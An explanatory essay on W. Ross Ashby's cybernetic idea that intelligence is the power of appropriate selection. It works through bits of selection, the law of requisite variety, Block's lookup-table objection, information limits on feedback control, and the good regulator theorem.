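# Intelligence as the power of appropriate selection, and whether machines can amplify it

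## Ashby, cybernetics and how selection is counted

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed that what people call intelligence may come down to the power to pick the right item out of many. A chess player picks a good move from the legal ones, and a child in an intelligence test, asked which toy is under the cover, picks the right word from the words it might have said. Ashby also argued that machinery could amplify this power, much as a crane amplifies its driver's strength, so people could build machines that solve problems beyond their builders. The proposal came out of cybernetics, a science of control that flourished after the Second World War, and it is hard to understand without knowing how Ashby counted possibilities.

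Ashby (1903–1972) came to cybernetics from medicine. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists his papers from the 1930s on the brain anatomy of people with mental disabilities and its relation to their intelligence, and later papers on electroconvulsive therapy. In the mid-1950s he was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester; by 1961 he was publishing from the Biological Computer Laboratory of the University of Illinois. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive (2018) lists among his main achievements the law of requisite variety, which limits what any controller can do, and the homeostat, a machine that restored its own stability after a disturbance. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* includes Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman among the people he influenced.

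The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, credits Ashby with the first paper to bring its central concepts together, published in 1940, eight years before Wiener's book named the field. Cyberneticists cared about what a system does and very little about what it consists of. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, illustrated the difference with a rabbit's egg. A biologist of the older school watches the egg grow and looks for the chemistry that supplies the energy. Ashby took the energy and some kind of growth for granted, and asked why the egg turns into a rabbit rather than something else we can imagine, such as a dog, a fish or a shapeless tumour.

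Ashby developed the selection idea over four texts. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) addressed the old argument that nothing can contain more design than its maker put into it. Roger Conant, who later edited Ashby's papers, summarized his answer as saying that a machine can, if its maker lets it draw information from its own experience. The *Introduction* is a textbook for biologists that requires only school algebra and discusses amplifying intelligence only on its last two pages. Ashby (1956) described a plan for such an amplifier at length in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, and Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented him to general readers as a "mathematically minded psychiatrist". Ashby (1961) presented his case to a computer conference in Los Angeles in *What is an intelligent machine?*

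### Counting possibilities

Ashby borrowed from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication the habit of asking what else an item might have been before asking anything else about it. The rest of his argument depends on this habit.

In his example, two enemy countries each hold a soldier prisoner, and each soldier's wife receives the message "I am well". Country A lets prisoners say they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill, while country B permits only "I am well". The first wife learns something about her husband's health, but the second learns only that her husband is alive. Since the messages are identical, the difference in what the wives learn must come from the set of messages each prisoner could have sent.

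Ashby called the number of distinguishable members of a set its variety. A string of twelve letters that contains only a, b and c has a variety of three. The count depends partly on the observer. A signaller with two semaphore arms, each with eight positions, can form 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

Varieties multiply and quickly grow large, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. Suppose a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, and his wife can tell their sex but not their breeds. Together they can sort chicks into 8 × 2 = 16 classes. In base-2 logarithms, this becomes 3 + 1 = 4. The unit is the bit, the amount of selection that halves the possibilities. Picking one item from N equally likely items takes log₂N bits. Twenty yes-or-no questions supply 20 bits, enough to single out one object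 from 1,048,576.

Ashby measured a selection by the fall in variety that it brings about:

selection in bits = log₂(possibilities before) − log₂(possibilities after)

Identifying one card in a 32-card pack, which runs from seven to ace in each suit, takes log₂32 = 5 bits. Someone who learns the suit first has eight cards left, and log₂8 = 3, so the suit was worth 2 bits. The remaining 3 bits could come from three questions that each halve the cards left, starting with whether the card is above a ten. The total is the same whether the suit comes first or last, and whether one person makes the whole selection or several share it. Ashby used the full pack of 52, which requires log₂52, or about 5.7 bits. He pointed out that a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit one cannot single out a card from that pack. It falls about 0.7 bits short, and no method of selection can make up the difference.

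All this assumes that the cards are equally likely. Shannon's more general rule is that an item with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to pick out. If a conjurer produces the ace of spades half of the time, and the other 31 cards share the remaining half equally, naming the ace takes 1 bit and naming any other card takes log₂62, or nearly 6 bits. The average drops from 5 bits to about 3.5. The size of a selection therefore depends on both the alternatives and their probabilities, which together make up the reference set.

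Often some possibilities are ruled out before selection begins. Ashby called this a constraint, meaning that fewer combinations occur than would occur if the parts varied freely. Three traffic lamps, each on or off, could show eight patterns, or 3 bits, but British traffic lights in Ashby's day showed only four, or 2 bits. Constraints can be slight or severe. Ten soldiers can line up in 3,628,800 ways, or nearly 22 bits. A rule that no two neighbours may share a birthday would exclude few of these, if any, while a rule that they line up by height would leave only one, provided no two are equally tall. Constraints make searching easier because they leave fewer possibilities to examine.

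### One item, two sizes of selection

Two people can pick the same thing and make selections of very different sizes. Ashby imagined that he needed a plumber and knew of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

That figure is based on the assumption that, before her employer spoke, she knew nothing that made one number in the book more likely than another. If she had already known that he wanted a plumber, and the directory listed forty of them, her selection would have been 5.3 bits. Both figures are correct for their own reference sets, which are the whole directory and the forty plumbers.

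In an exercise in the *Introduction*, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is nearly 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 printed dots, each with ten possible intensities, but only about 1.6 bits if it is treated as the Queen's choice from three submitted drawings. Ashby left readers to explain the difference, but it is plain from the surrounding text that he thought the measure applies to an act of selection from a set of possibilities, and never to the finished thing. The question of how much design a machine contains therefore has no answer unless we say what the machine might have been instead.

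This is a drawback. Unlike mass or length, the measured amount of selection can change when someone thinks of more alternatives. A claim about bits of selection is therefore only as good as its reference set, and two honest people may choose different sets. In the card example nobody would dispute the set, because the pack is lying on the table. The set of alternatives to a social policy or a scientific theory is much less obvious.

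### Goals without minds

Counting bits measures how large a selection is, but not whether it was a good one. A child who names the wrong toy has narrowed the possibilities as much as a child who names the right one. Calling a selection appropriate requires a criterion for which possibilities count as right, and this seems awkward for machines. We naturally judge people's choices by their purposes, but it is unclear what it would mean for a water heater to have a purpose.

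Ashby found his answer in biology, in the question of what it means for an animal to survive. A mouse that meets a cat can be in many states, such as crouching or running, warm or cold, with two ears or with one. An observer marks some of these states as "living mouse" and excludes others, such as being in four pieces. To say that the mouse survived need only mean that the encounter left it in one of the marked states. One can usually describe these states by a few quantities that have to stay within limits, such as temperature or blood volume. These quantities are called the essential variables.

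Disturbances threaten to push the essential variables out of bounds, and a regulator is whatever acts to keep them in. Some regulators are barriers, like a tortoise's shell. Others get information about the threat and counter it, as a fencer without armour does when he watches his opponent and parries. Ashby noticed that both kinds, when they succeed, stop variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. If two heated water baths are exposed to the same draughts and cold flasks for a day, the better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no sign of them.

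On this account, a goal is a region, meaning the set of states within which someone or something is to keep the variables. An incubating room has one region and a refrigerating room another. A region can combine several conditions, including conditions about time. Ashby's example was a thermostat that must usually hold the temperature between 36 and 37 degrees and must also recover within one minute if something shifts it by ten degrees. A goal can also involve movement. A searchlight following an aircraft swings across the sky to keep the angle between its beam and the aircraft at zero. Ashby extended the idea to societies. His sample goal for an economy was fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. One can check each of these conditions with statistics, without asking what purpose the economy has.

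With goals in this form, building a regulator becomes a selection like any other. Ashby showed this with a small game. An opponent picks 1, 2 or 3. The regulator sees the number and replies with one of three Greek letters, and a table converts each pair into an outcome, *a*, *b* or *c*. The goal is to get *a* every time, and for each number exactly one reply produces it. A complete rule for replying assigns one of three letters to each of three numbers, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules, of which one always succeeds. Choosing that rule is a selection of about 4.75 bits. If the goal changes from *a* to *b*, the size of the selection stays the same but a different rule is correct. The number of bits therefore doesn't indicate the goal, which has to be specified separately.

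Throughout the *Introduction*, Ashby took the criterion for selection as given, assuming that outside considerations had already settled the goal. Natural selection has settled it for an animal, and an engineer has settled it for a thermostat. Goals were still important to his account of intelligence. In the 1961 paper, he called only goal-seeking processes intelligent "par excellence", and he identified them with those that show high power of appropriate selection.

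This notion of a goal may seem too broad, since it covers even a pebble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom when nudged and so keeps a variable within limits. Ashby would have accepted that. In *Design for a Brain*, his other major book, he held that every isolated system that follows fixed laws is selective, because it runs down towards some equilibrium and stays there. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* rightly calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle. Still, the breadth of the definition is partly deliberate. If the pebble and the fencer both have goals, then having a goal cannot be what makes the fencer impressive. They must differ in how much selection each can manage, and against how wide a range of disturbances.

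On the last pages of the *Introduction*, Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection, so it is "not impossible" that intellectual power and the power of appropriate selection are the same thing. If they are, and if selection can grow from one stage to the next, then people can amplify intellect as they have amplified muscle. He offered this as speculation, and it raises three questions that have outlasted cybernetics. Is intelligence really selection, or does the definition leave out something that matters? Can a person who makes a small selection set up a machine that makes a larger one, without anyone adding uncounted bits along the way? And is there a single measure of selection power, when the count for the same plumber can be 1 bit or 15.6?

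## What it means to define intelligence as appropriate selection

Ashby's case for equating intelligence with selection starts from the claim that right answers are common. Any random sequence, he wrote, contains all the answers to our problems if it is long enough. He made this case most fully in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, which Conant later reprinted in a chapter called *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*.

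Ashby's example was the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1, which a child might doodle without understanding it. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary symbols are enough to single out the equation. Each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air turns left or right after a collision, and an observer could record its turns as binary symbols. Ashby estimated that the equation would appear in these symbols over 100,000 times a second. He gave no working, but the figure is about right. A cubic centimetre of air holds some 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, and each collides several billion times a second. That makes roughly 10²⁹ symbols a second, or 10²⁷ blocks of 73, and about one block in 10²² is the equation.

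The air emits false equations as often as true ones of the same length, so nobody would call it a mathematician. A child new to mathematics has the same failing, and will write that cos²x + sin²x = 2. With experience the child stops writing the false versions, and so becomes, in Ashby's phrase, "not more but less productive". Ashby thought geniuses were remarkable for how well they reject ideas, and that people were wrong to admire them for producing new ones. A kaleidoscope or the entrails of a sheep will supply plenty of new ideas to anyone willing to interpret them.

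Ashby also appealed to the way people set and mark problems. The *Introduction* goes through a typical puzzle book, in which the reader has to find one number among all the numbers of apples John might have in his sack, or one line among all those a pencil could draw through a pattern of dots. A child asked in an intelligence test how to find a ball in a field must pick one of the few suitable paths. To survive, an animal also has to find, among all the things it could do, those that keep its essential variables within limits. Ashby found it hard to think of any problem, playful or serious, whose solution requires more than an appropriate selection.

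This last step is weaker than it looks. We can describe any answer to any question as a selection from the possible answers, so test answers will fit that description too. And we may learn little about how someone performs a task from how we score it. The height of the bar determines what counts as a successful high jump, for example, but we learn very little from it about how the athlete jumps.

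### How much Ashby claimed

Ashby stopped short of claiming that intelligence is selection. In the 1956 paper he said he did not intend to inquire into the "real" nature of intelligence, "whatever that may mean". In the *Introduction* he said only that the two "may be equivalent", and then imagined a talking Black Box, a machine whose insides nobody can inspect. If it persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, he thought, we could hardly deny that it was showing the "behavioral equivalent" of high intelligence, a phrase that leaves open whether something might be missing inside.

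Ashby made the claim more boldly in private. In *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1952) summed up one entry with the words "The essence of intelligence is selection", and an index heading for it is "Intelligence equals power of selection". Neither includes the "may" of his published wording. But the journal was a working notebook, so the published wording is probably a better guide to what he was prepared to defend. In the 1961 paper, he also narrowed the claim by first setting aside the processes peculiar to living brains, which he considered interesting but neither intelligent nor stupid.

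We can read Ashby as making a modest claim, that anything which reliably picks right answers does what we want intelligence to do, or an ambitious one, that there is nothing more to intelligence than this. His plan for an amplifier depends only on the modest claim, while most of the philosophical objections are to the ambitious one.

### Relative to a goal and an environment

A selection has to be appropriate to something, so on Ashby's definition intelligence is always relative to a situation. The Cybernetics Society's *What Ashby Says*, a collection of aphorisms from his card index, includes his warning against giving the President an English chauffeur who has driven on the left for thirty years. The chauffeur is as skilled in Washington as he was in London, but his best-trained habits now make a crash more likely, and a complete beginner might be safer. Ashby concluded that every piece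 of wisdom becomes the worst folly in the opposite environment, and he thought a general intelligence about as likely as a universal weapon.

Conant's summary of the 1961 paper applies the same idea to comparisons between clever brains and stupid computers. These comparisons are usually made in the everyday environment, for which evolution and decades of learning have prepared the brain. Ashby thought this made them unfair to the machines.

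Intelligence tests also depend on somebody's criterion. In another aphorism, Ashby held that such a test measures how far the tester and the subject think alike. This weakens his use of the same tests as evidence for his definition. If a high score means agreement with the tester, the tests show that testers have a criterion, but not much about intelligence. Ashby could reasonably reply that every judgement of intelligence uses somebody's criterion and that the tests merely make this easy to see, but then he can't also treat the tests as an independent check.

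This relativity can be overstated. For any habit of choice, someone can describe an environment in which it fails, but we are unlikely to meet most of those environments. London and Washington have different traffic rules but the same laws of physics. Ashby remarked that gradual, continuous change is common in nature, and that chess is an untypical problem because moving one piece by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. A system that exploits common regularities could therefore do well in most of the places where anyone would want to use it, though it would still not be intelligent in the abstract.

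### Trying the definition on hard cases

Ashby used the garden sieve as an everyday example of a selector because it separates stones from soil. Suppose a gardener tips in 10,000 lumps, half of them stones. Sorting each lump correctly is a 1-bit selection, so the sieve makes 10,000 bits of appropriate selection in about a minute, while the secretary who found the plumber's number made 15.6 bits. Taken literally, the definition makes the sieve far more intelligent than the secretary, which can't be right.

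The natural fix is to count the range of problems as well as the number of bits. The sieve sorts only by size, so it can't help the gardener separate flint from limestone when the pieces are equally big, whereas the secretary can look up any name in the directory. This fix is consistent with what Ashby wrote, since his Black Box had to cope with difficult problems, in the plural. By this measure the sieve still has a very small and very narrow intelligence, which is odd but harmless.

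Lucky guessing raises a different difficulty. If a million people each call twenty coin tosses, one of them will probably get all twenty right. That record looks exactly like a 20-bit selection. But the definition is about a power of selection, which depends on what someone would do again. On the next twenty tosses, the winner will get about ten right. So the definition correctly excludes the lucky guesser, provided that we treat a run of successes as evidence of the power, not as the power itself. In the 1961 paper, Ashby added that selection better than chance comes only from information received and processed, a claim that needs a separate argument.

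Ashby welcomed natural selection as a case of appropriate selection. He saw the closest formal similarity between Darwinian adaptation and the way his proposed machine would find solutions. Making a good regulator is itself an act of regulation, so every regulator seems to need an earlier one to make it. Ashby answered this regress in the *Introduction* by saying that the earth is very old and that natural selection has favoured regulators throughout its history.

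The definition therefore implies that the process that produced the eye showed a high power of appropriate selection. Ashby's definition doesn't require foresight, though many people would hesitate to call evolution intelligent without it. The criterion for what counts as appropriate is a more serious problem. An engineer decides the temperature of a water bath before building it, but if "appropriate" in evolution means only "whatever survived", then every outcome is a success and none can be better than chance. Ashby came close to conceding this when he called a species "fundamentally aimless" and said it finds its goals as it goes along.

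An observer can avoid this problem by stating the criterion separately. For example, we can compare how often random variation alone would produce an organ that forms a sharp image with what variation and selection have produced together. This comparison is meaningful, and evolution does very well in it. We may still hesitate to call a process that takes millions of years intelligent, because we usually expect intelligent people to be quick, but Ashby's definition doesn't include speed.

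### Block's table of answers

The most serious objection to this definition is a table of right answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined using one to pass Turing's test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and has to decide whether the other party is a person. Programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that opens with all three lines, and it continues in this way until the time is up.

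The machine's replies are as good as those of the people who wrote the conversations in its table, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and therefore that no purely behavioural definition can be right. Defining intelligence as a power rather than a record of success excludes the lucky guesser, but it doesn't exclude this machine, which would have done equally well in any other conversation the judge might have started.

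Ashby's Black Box is vulnerable to this argument, since a box with Block's table inside would persistently give correct answers. One defence is that the programmers did the selecting. They picked the sensible conversations out of all the possible strings, and the table just stores their picks. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes a similar point about chess. If the programmer explicitly lists all the good moves, the computer can be no better than its designer. Block also credited the intelligence in his example to the programmers.

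This defence keeps the link between intelligence and selection, but it means we have to open the box, or at least learn its history, to find out who did the selecting. Ashby would have to give up the idea that correct answers are enough.

Another defence is that nobody could build the table. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, because most letters are fairly predictable from the ones before. At that rate, a conversation of 1,000 letters could run in about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or 10³⁰¹. Ashby's rough estimate of the number of atoms in the visible universe, made for another purpose, was about 10⁷³. Block knew this problem, and answered that a definition has to classify possible cases correctly, including ones that nobody will ever build.

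Block is right about definitions, so his argument defeats the ambitious claim in its purely behavioural form, but it barely affects the modest claim. A machine of ordinary size that answers well across an enormous range of unforeseen questions cannot be looking up all the answers. Passing the Black Box test is therefore quite good evidence of intelligence, even though the test is a bad definition of it.

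### Where the candidates come from

Ashby's definition fits a mathematician who answers an old question more easily than one who poses a new one. Ashby could say that a question is also a string of symbols, which the mathematician has selected from all the others. But it is harder to say what makes that selection appropriate. A proof is either valid or not, while a question is good if it proves fruitful, which may take fifty years to find out. In Ashby's puzzles, the possibilities and the test of success were already settled. His definition covers posing questions only if we treat it as solving some larger problem, such as how to make progress in geometry, and then somebody has to say what would count as progress.

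The main objection to this account is that Ashby made producing candidates sound too easy. Conant, in his introduction to the 1956 paper, agreed with him that generating a set of moves or answers takes no great intelligence and that the hard part is selecting the right one. This is true in chess, where any beginner can list the legal moves, but much less plausible for a proof or a peace treaty.

Random activity contains all the answers only if we have an unlimited amount of it, as Ashby's own example shows if we lengthen the equation. Each extra symbol makes the right string 50 times rarer. At Ashby's rate, a particular string of 20 symbols would turn up in the cubic centimetre of air about once in three months, and one of 25 symbols about once in 77 million years. Most answers worth having are longer than 25 symbols.

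Useful generators are therefore far from random. Suppose a student looking for a trigonometric identity jots down promising equations, and one in every thousand is cos²x + sin²x = 1. Picking it out of the student's notes takes about 10 bits of selection, while picking it out of all strings of 13 symbols takes 73. The student's habits had therefore supplied about 63 of the 73 bits before anyone chose from the notes.

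Ashby could reasonably reply that a generator of this kind is itself a selector. In the *Introduction*, he noted that in Shannon's theory every act of communication is a selection, because one particular message appears when others might have. In the 1956 paper, he added that a problem-solver who knows from past experience that solutions are unlikely to lie in certain regions can start the search partway to its goal. The student has done much of the rejecting in advance, over years of training. The total is still 73 bits, just as identifying a card takes the same number of bits whether we learn its suit first or last.

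The reply saves the definition but gives up some of the rhetoric that made it attractive. If a good generator is a selector, then the claim that nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas is false, because only bad ideas are easy to generate. A person whose ideas are mostly good deserves admiration for producing them, even if they never visibly reject one, and Ashby's contrast between being productive and being selective disappears.

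This reply works less well against another version of the objection, that someone has to decide what the possibilities are before anyone can choose among them. Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, describes intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and to choose among the things distinguished, to a degree better than chance. Krippendorff called drawing distinctions creative and choosing reductive, and thought that Ashby had largely attended to choosing. Tests with fixed alternatives also measure mainly choosing, because the tester has already drawn the distinctions. Krippendorff expected the ability to draw distinctions to show itself in innovations, avant-garde art and social deviance.

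The town of Königsberg had seven bridges, and people wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each of them exactly once. The possible walks are endless if we distinguish them by route, pace and stops along the way. In the 1730s the mathematician Leonhard Euler saw that only the order of crossings matters, which leaves at most 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders to check. He didn't need to check them, because a walker who enters a piece of land by one bridge must leave it by another, so every piece except the first and last must have an even number of bridges. Königsberg had four pieces, all with odd numbers, so the walk is impossible. Someone selecting from the set of walks could have rejected every one, but this answer would not have been among the candidates.

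Ashby might say that Euler was selecting too, from the possible ways of describing the town. Then we can ask who drew up that set of descriptions, and the regress begins again. Ashby could stop it where he did before, by saying that evolution and learning have left us with ways of dividing up the world that worked in the past, without anyone having to list the alternatives. This is a plausible account of where our distinctions come from.

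However, nobody can list the descriptions that Euler might have tried, so nobody can say how many bits of selection it took to find the right one. Also, if everything that might have turned out differently counts as a selection, no observation could show that intelligence involves anything else. The definition has content when someone can state the possibilities and the criterion in advance. Ashby took most of his examples from puzzle books, intelligence tests and thermostats, which all meet that condition.

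## Why selection needs information

Ashby thought that people and computers alike can pick the right item from a set of possibilities, as judged by a stated criterion, more often than chance only by receiving and processing information. In his view, even a genius can't simply know the answer. By this reasoning, a doctor who regularly picks the right diagnosis from dozens of possible ones must have got information about her patients, perhaps from their symptoms together with years of training, even if she can't say what it was.

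A guessing game shows why this is plausible. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 16 boxes. If a player's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, she will win one game in 16 on average, however she chooses. Now suppose a helper who knows where the prize is can flash one of four coloured lights. The player can match each colour to only one box, so she can find the prize in at most four of the boxes, and will win at most four games in 16 on average. A 2-bit hint therefore multiplies her chances by at most four.

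Ashby's claim can fail for an individual who has been lucky. Suppose the prize is in box 7 half the time, and the player always says "seven" out of superstition. She will go on winning half her games without having learned anything. Unlike the lucky coin-caller, she would do just as well next time, so she seems to have a real power of selection. The claim is true only of the ways people acquire such habits. She could have become superstitious about any of the 16 numbers, and the average player with a favourite number wins one game in 16. A habit that fits the world comes either from past information, including the kind that natural selection leaves behind, or from luck.

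### The law of requisite variety

In the *Introduction*, Ashby gave the claim a numerical form, which he called the law of requisite variety. It concerns larger versions of his game with numbers and Greek letters, in which each row of the table is a disturbance and each column is a response. Ashby added the condition that no outcome may appear twice in the same column, so if a regulator always makes the same response, different disturbances always produce different outcomes.

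For example, suppose a disturbance pushes a pointer to any position from 0 to 15, and the regulator can then move it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. Part of the table looks like this:

| Disturbance | Back 0 | Back 1 | Back 2 | Back 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

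A good regulator moves the pointer from positions 0 to 3 back to 0, from positions 4 to 7 back to 4, and so on. The pointer then always ends at 0, 4, 8 or 12, so the 16 disturbances produce only four outcomes.

No regulator with four responses can do better. Any particular outcome appears at most once in each column, and so at most four times in the table. It can therefore deal with at most four disturbances, and 16 disturbances need at least 16/4 = 4 outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, the same argument gives

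number of outcomes ≥ r / c

or, in logarithms,

log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses)

In the pointer example this is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of outcomes, a limit Ashby summarized by saying that only variety can destroy variety. Holding the pointer at a single position would therefore take 16 responses.

The law sets a minimum number of outcomes that a regulator may be unable to reach. Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes, but with the entries in his table the best strategy leaves five.

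Ashby insisted that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it is a fact about rectangular tables, which no new electronic circuit could overturn. Dewhurst (1991) criticized the law on these grounds in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling it a limited tautology and warning that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both descriptions seem fair. The theorem is certain, but whether a real situation satisfies its condition is an empirical question.

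The condition often fails in practice, because surroundings absorb some disturbances without help. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum from r/c to r/(kc). With a tortoise's shell, for example, many different blows have the same harmless result.

Ashby's boldest application of the law of requisite variety is doubtful. He held that Hitler's control over Germany, which people called total, amounted by this law to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he admitted that the claim still needed testing. One man can certainly give only one man's worth of distinct orders. But a dictator who cares only whether anyone rebels is indifferent to most of what his subjects do. Many of their different actions therefore lead to the same outcome for him, and a few crude responses may be enough to control them.

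### From variety to information

A regulator that can't tell disturbances apart gains nothing from having many responses. If the pointer's regulator sees only whether the position is odd or even, it can use only two of its four responses. Ashby therefore also stated the law as a limit on communication, saying that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. In one of his exercises, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, and faces ten dangers that may each be present or absent in any second. The nerve carries 2,000 bits a second and the dangers amount to at most 10 bits a second, so the nerve has plenty of capacity, though the insect still needs to use it well.

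Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses Shannon's entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits needed to identify an item. If D is the disturbance, R the response and O the outcome, then under a condition like the one on the table,

H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

Here H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. If the regulator chooses its responses at random, knowing the disturbance doesn't help us predict them, so the two terms in the bracket are equal and the regulator achieves nothing, however varied its behaviour. If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and all the regulator's variety can contribute to regulation. We now call the bracket the mutual information between disturbance and response, so this version of the law already implies that regulation requires information.

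The rule that selection needs information closely resembles Shannon's tenth theorem, which is about correcting a noisy message. An observer who can see both what was sent and what arrived passes corrections to the receiver along a second channel. According to the theorem, the amount of noise these corrections can remove is limited to the amount of information the second channel can carry. If noise flips one binary symbol in a hundred at random, the corrections take about 81 bits per thousand symbols. Only about ten of those symbols are wrong, but the observer has to indicate where they are.

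Ashby compares the disturbance to noise and the regulator to a correction channel. The message is a constant, since the regulator is meant to keep the temperature or blood volume the same whatever happens. He returned to this comparison in his 1958 paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted 1991).

The comparison also helped Ashby explain why the higher animals have sensitive skins and look for novelty in play, which seems odd if survival means keeping variety away from the essential variables. He argued that an animal can use the variety that comes in through its senses to block the variety that threatens its life.

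### What a bit of information is worth

The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd put a price on information in control. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, distinguished open-loop control, which acts without looking, from closed-loop control, which first gathers information about the system. A hand brake is open-loop and a thermostat is closed-loop. Their main result is

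ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the system's state before the controller acts, and C is the controller's state, which determines its action. ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller observes the system before acting, and ΔH_open is the largest fall that any action could achieve without observation. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits of information the controller has about the system. Each bit can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty about the system.

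Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a machine can either turn it over or leave it alone. The coin's entropy is 1 bit. Without a sensor, the machine leaves the coin as uncertain as before, so ΔH_open is zero. A perfect sensor supplies 1 bit, so the machine can turn over tails and leave heads, which removes all the uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only about 0.53 bits. The coin then ends up tails one time in ten, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The machine has therefore removed about 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor supplied.

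If the machine has a hand that can place any coin heads up, it no longer needs a sensor, because one action turns both starting states into the same final state. ΔH_open is 1 bit, and I(X;C) can be zero. So uncertainty can sometimes be reduced without information about the present state. Some actions are good whatever the state is, like the tortoise's shell, though someone or something still has to choose such an action over the others.

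Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defined ΔH_open as the largest entropy reduction a blind action can achieve from any starting distribution, which may be larger than it can achieve from the actual one. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups, A to D. One lever moves a marble from B to A and leaves it in place if it is in any other cup. Another moves a marble from C or D to A, from A to C, and from B to D. Pulling either lever blindly lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that learns whether the marble is in the first two cups or the last two can always get it into A, so one bit of information improves the result by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds, because pulling the first lever blindly would remove a whole bit if the marble were equally likely to be in A or B.

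Entropy, like Ashby's count of bits, does not depend on the goal. A machine that always leaves the coin showing tails removes as much uncertainty as one that always leaves it showing heads.

Some systems keep creating new uncertainty, so observing them once is not enough. In a chaotic system where small errors double at every step, a controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the error from growing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of costs, and it also applies related ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a minimum information rate for continuous control from the entropy rate of the system's passive dynamics.

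A controller can also regulate better if it detects the cause of an error before the error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, compared regulators that respond to errors with those that respond to their causes. A centre in a cow's brain makes the animal generate more heat when its blood cools, but this kind of regulation can never be perfect because the blood has to cool first. When icy air blows past a cow, however, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first.

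### Does a good regulator need a model?

People still use the title of that paper as a slogan to argue that brains and intelligent machines must contain models of the world. Conant and Ashby proved a much more modest theorem. They considered a system S, whose states have fixed probabilities, and a regulator R, whose response may depend on the state. State and response together determine an outcome Z, and the best regulators minimize the entropy H(Z). Under the theorem, the simplest of these best regulators always makes the same response to the same state, so its response is a function of the state.

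The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state a best regulator sometimes makes a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common, or towards either if they are equally common, would lower the entropy of the outcomes. This is impossible, because a best regulator already makes that entropy as low as it can be. All the responses it makes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one and drop the rest without changing the outcomes.

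This falls short of the slogan in two ways. First, it doesn't cover every good regulator. If two responses to the same disturbance work equally well, a regulator can choose between them at random and do as well as any other, but its response is then not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Second, a function of the state can be a very poor model of it. If one response works in every state, the simplest best regulator always makes that response, and we could learn nothing about the system by studying the regulator.

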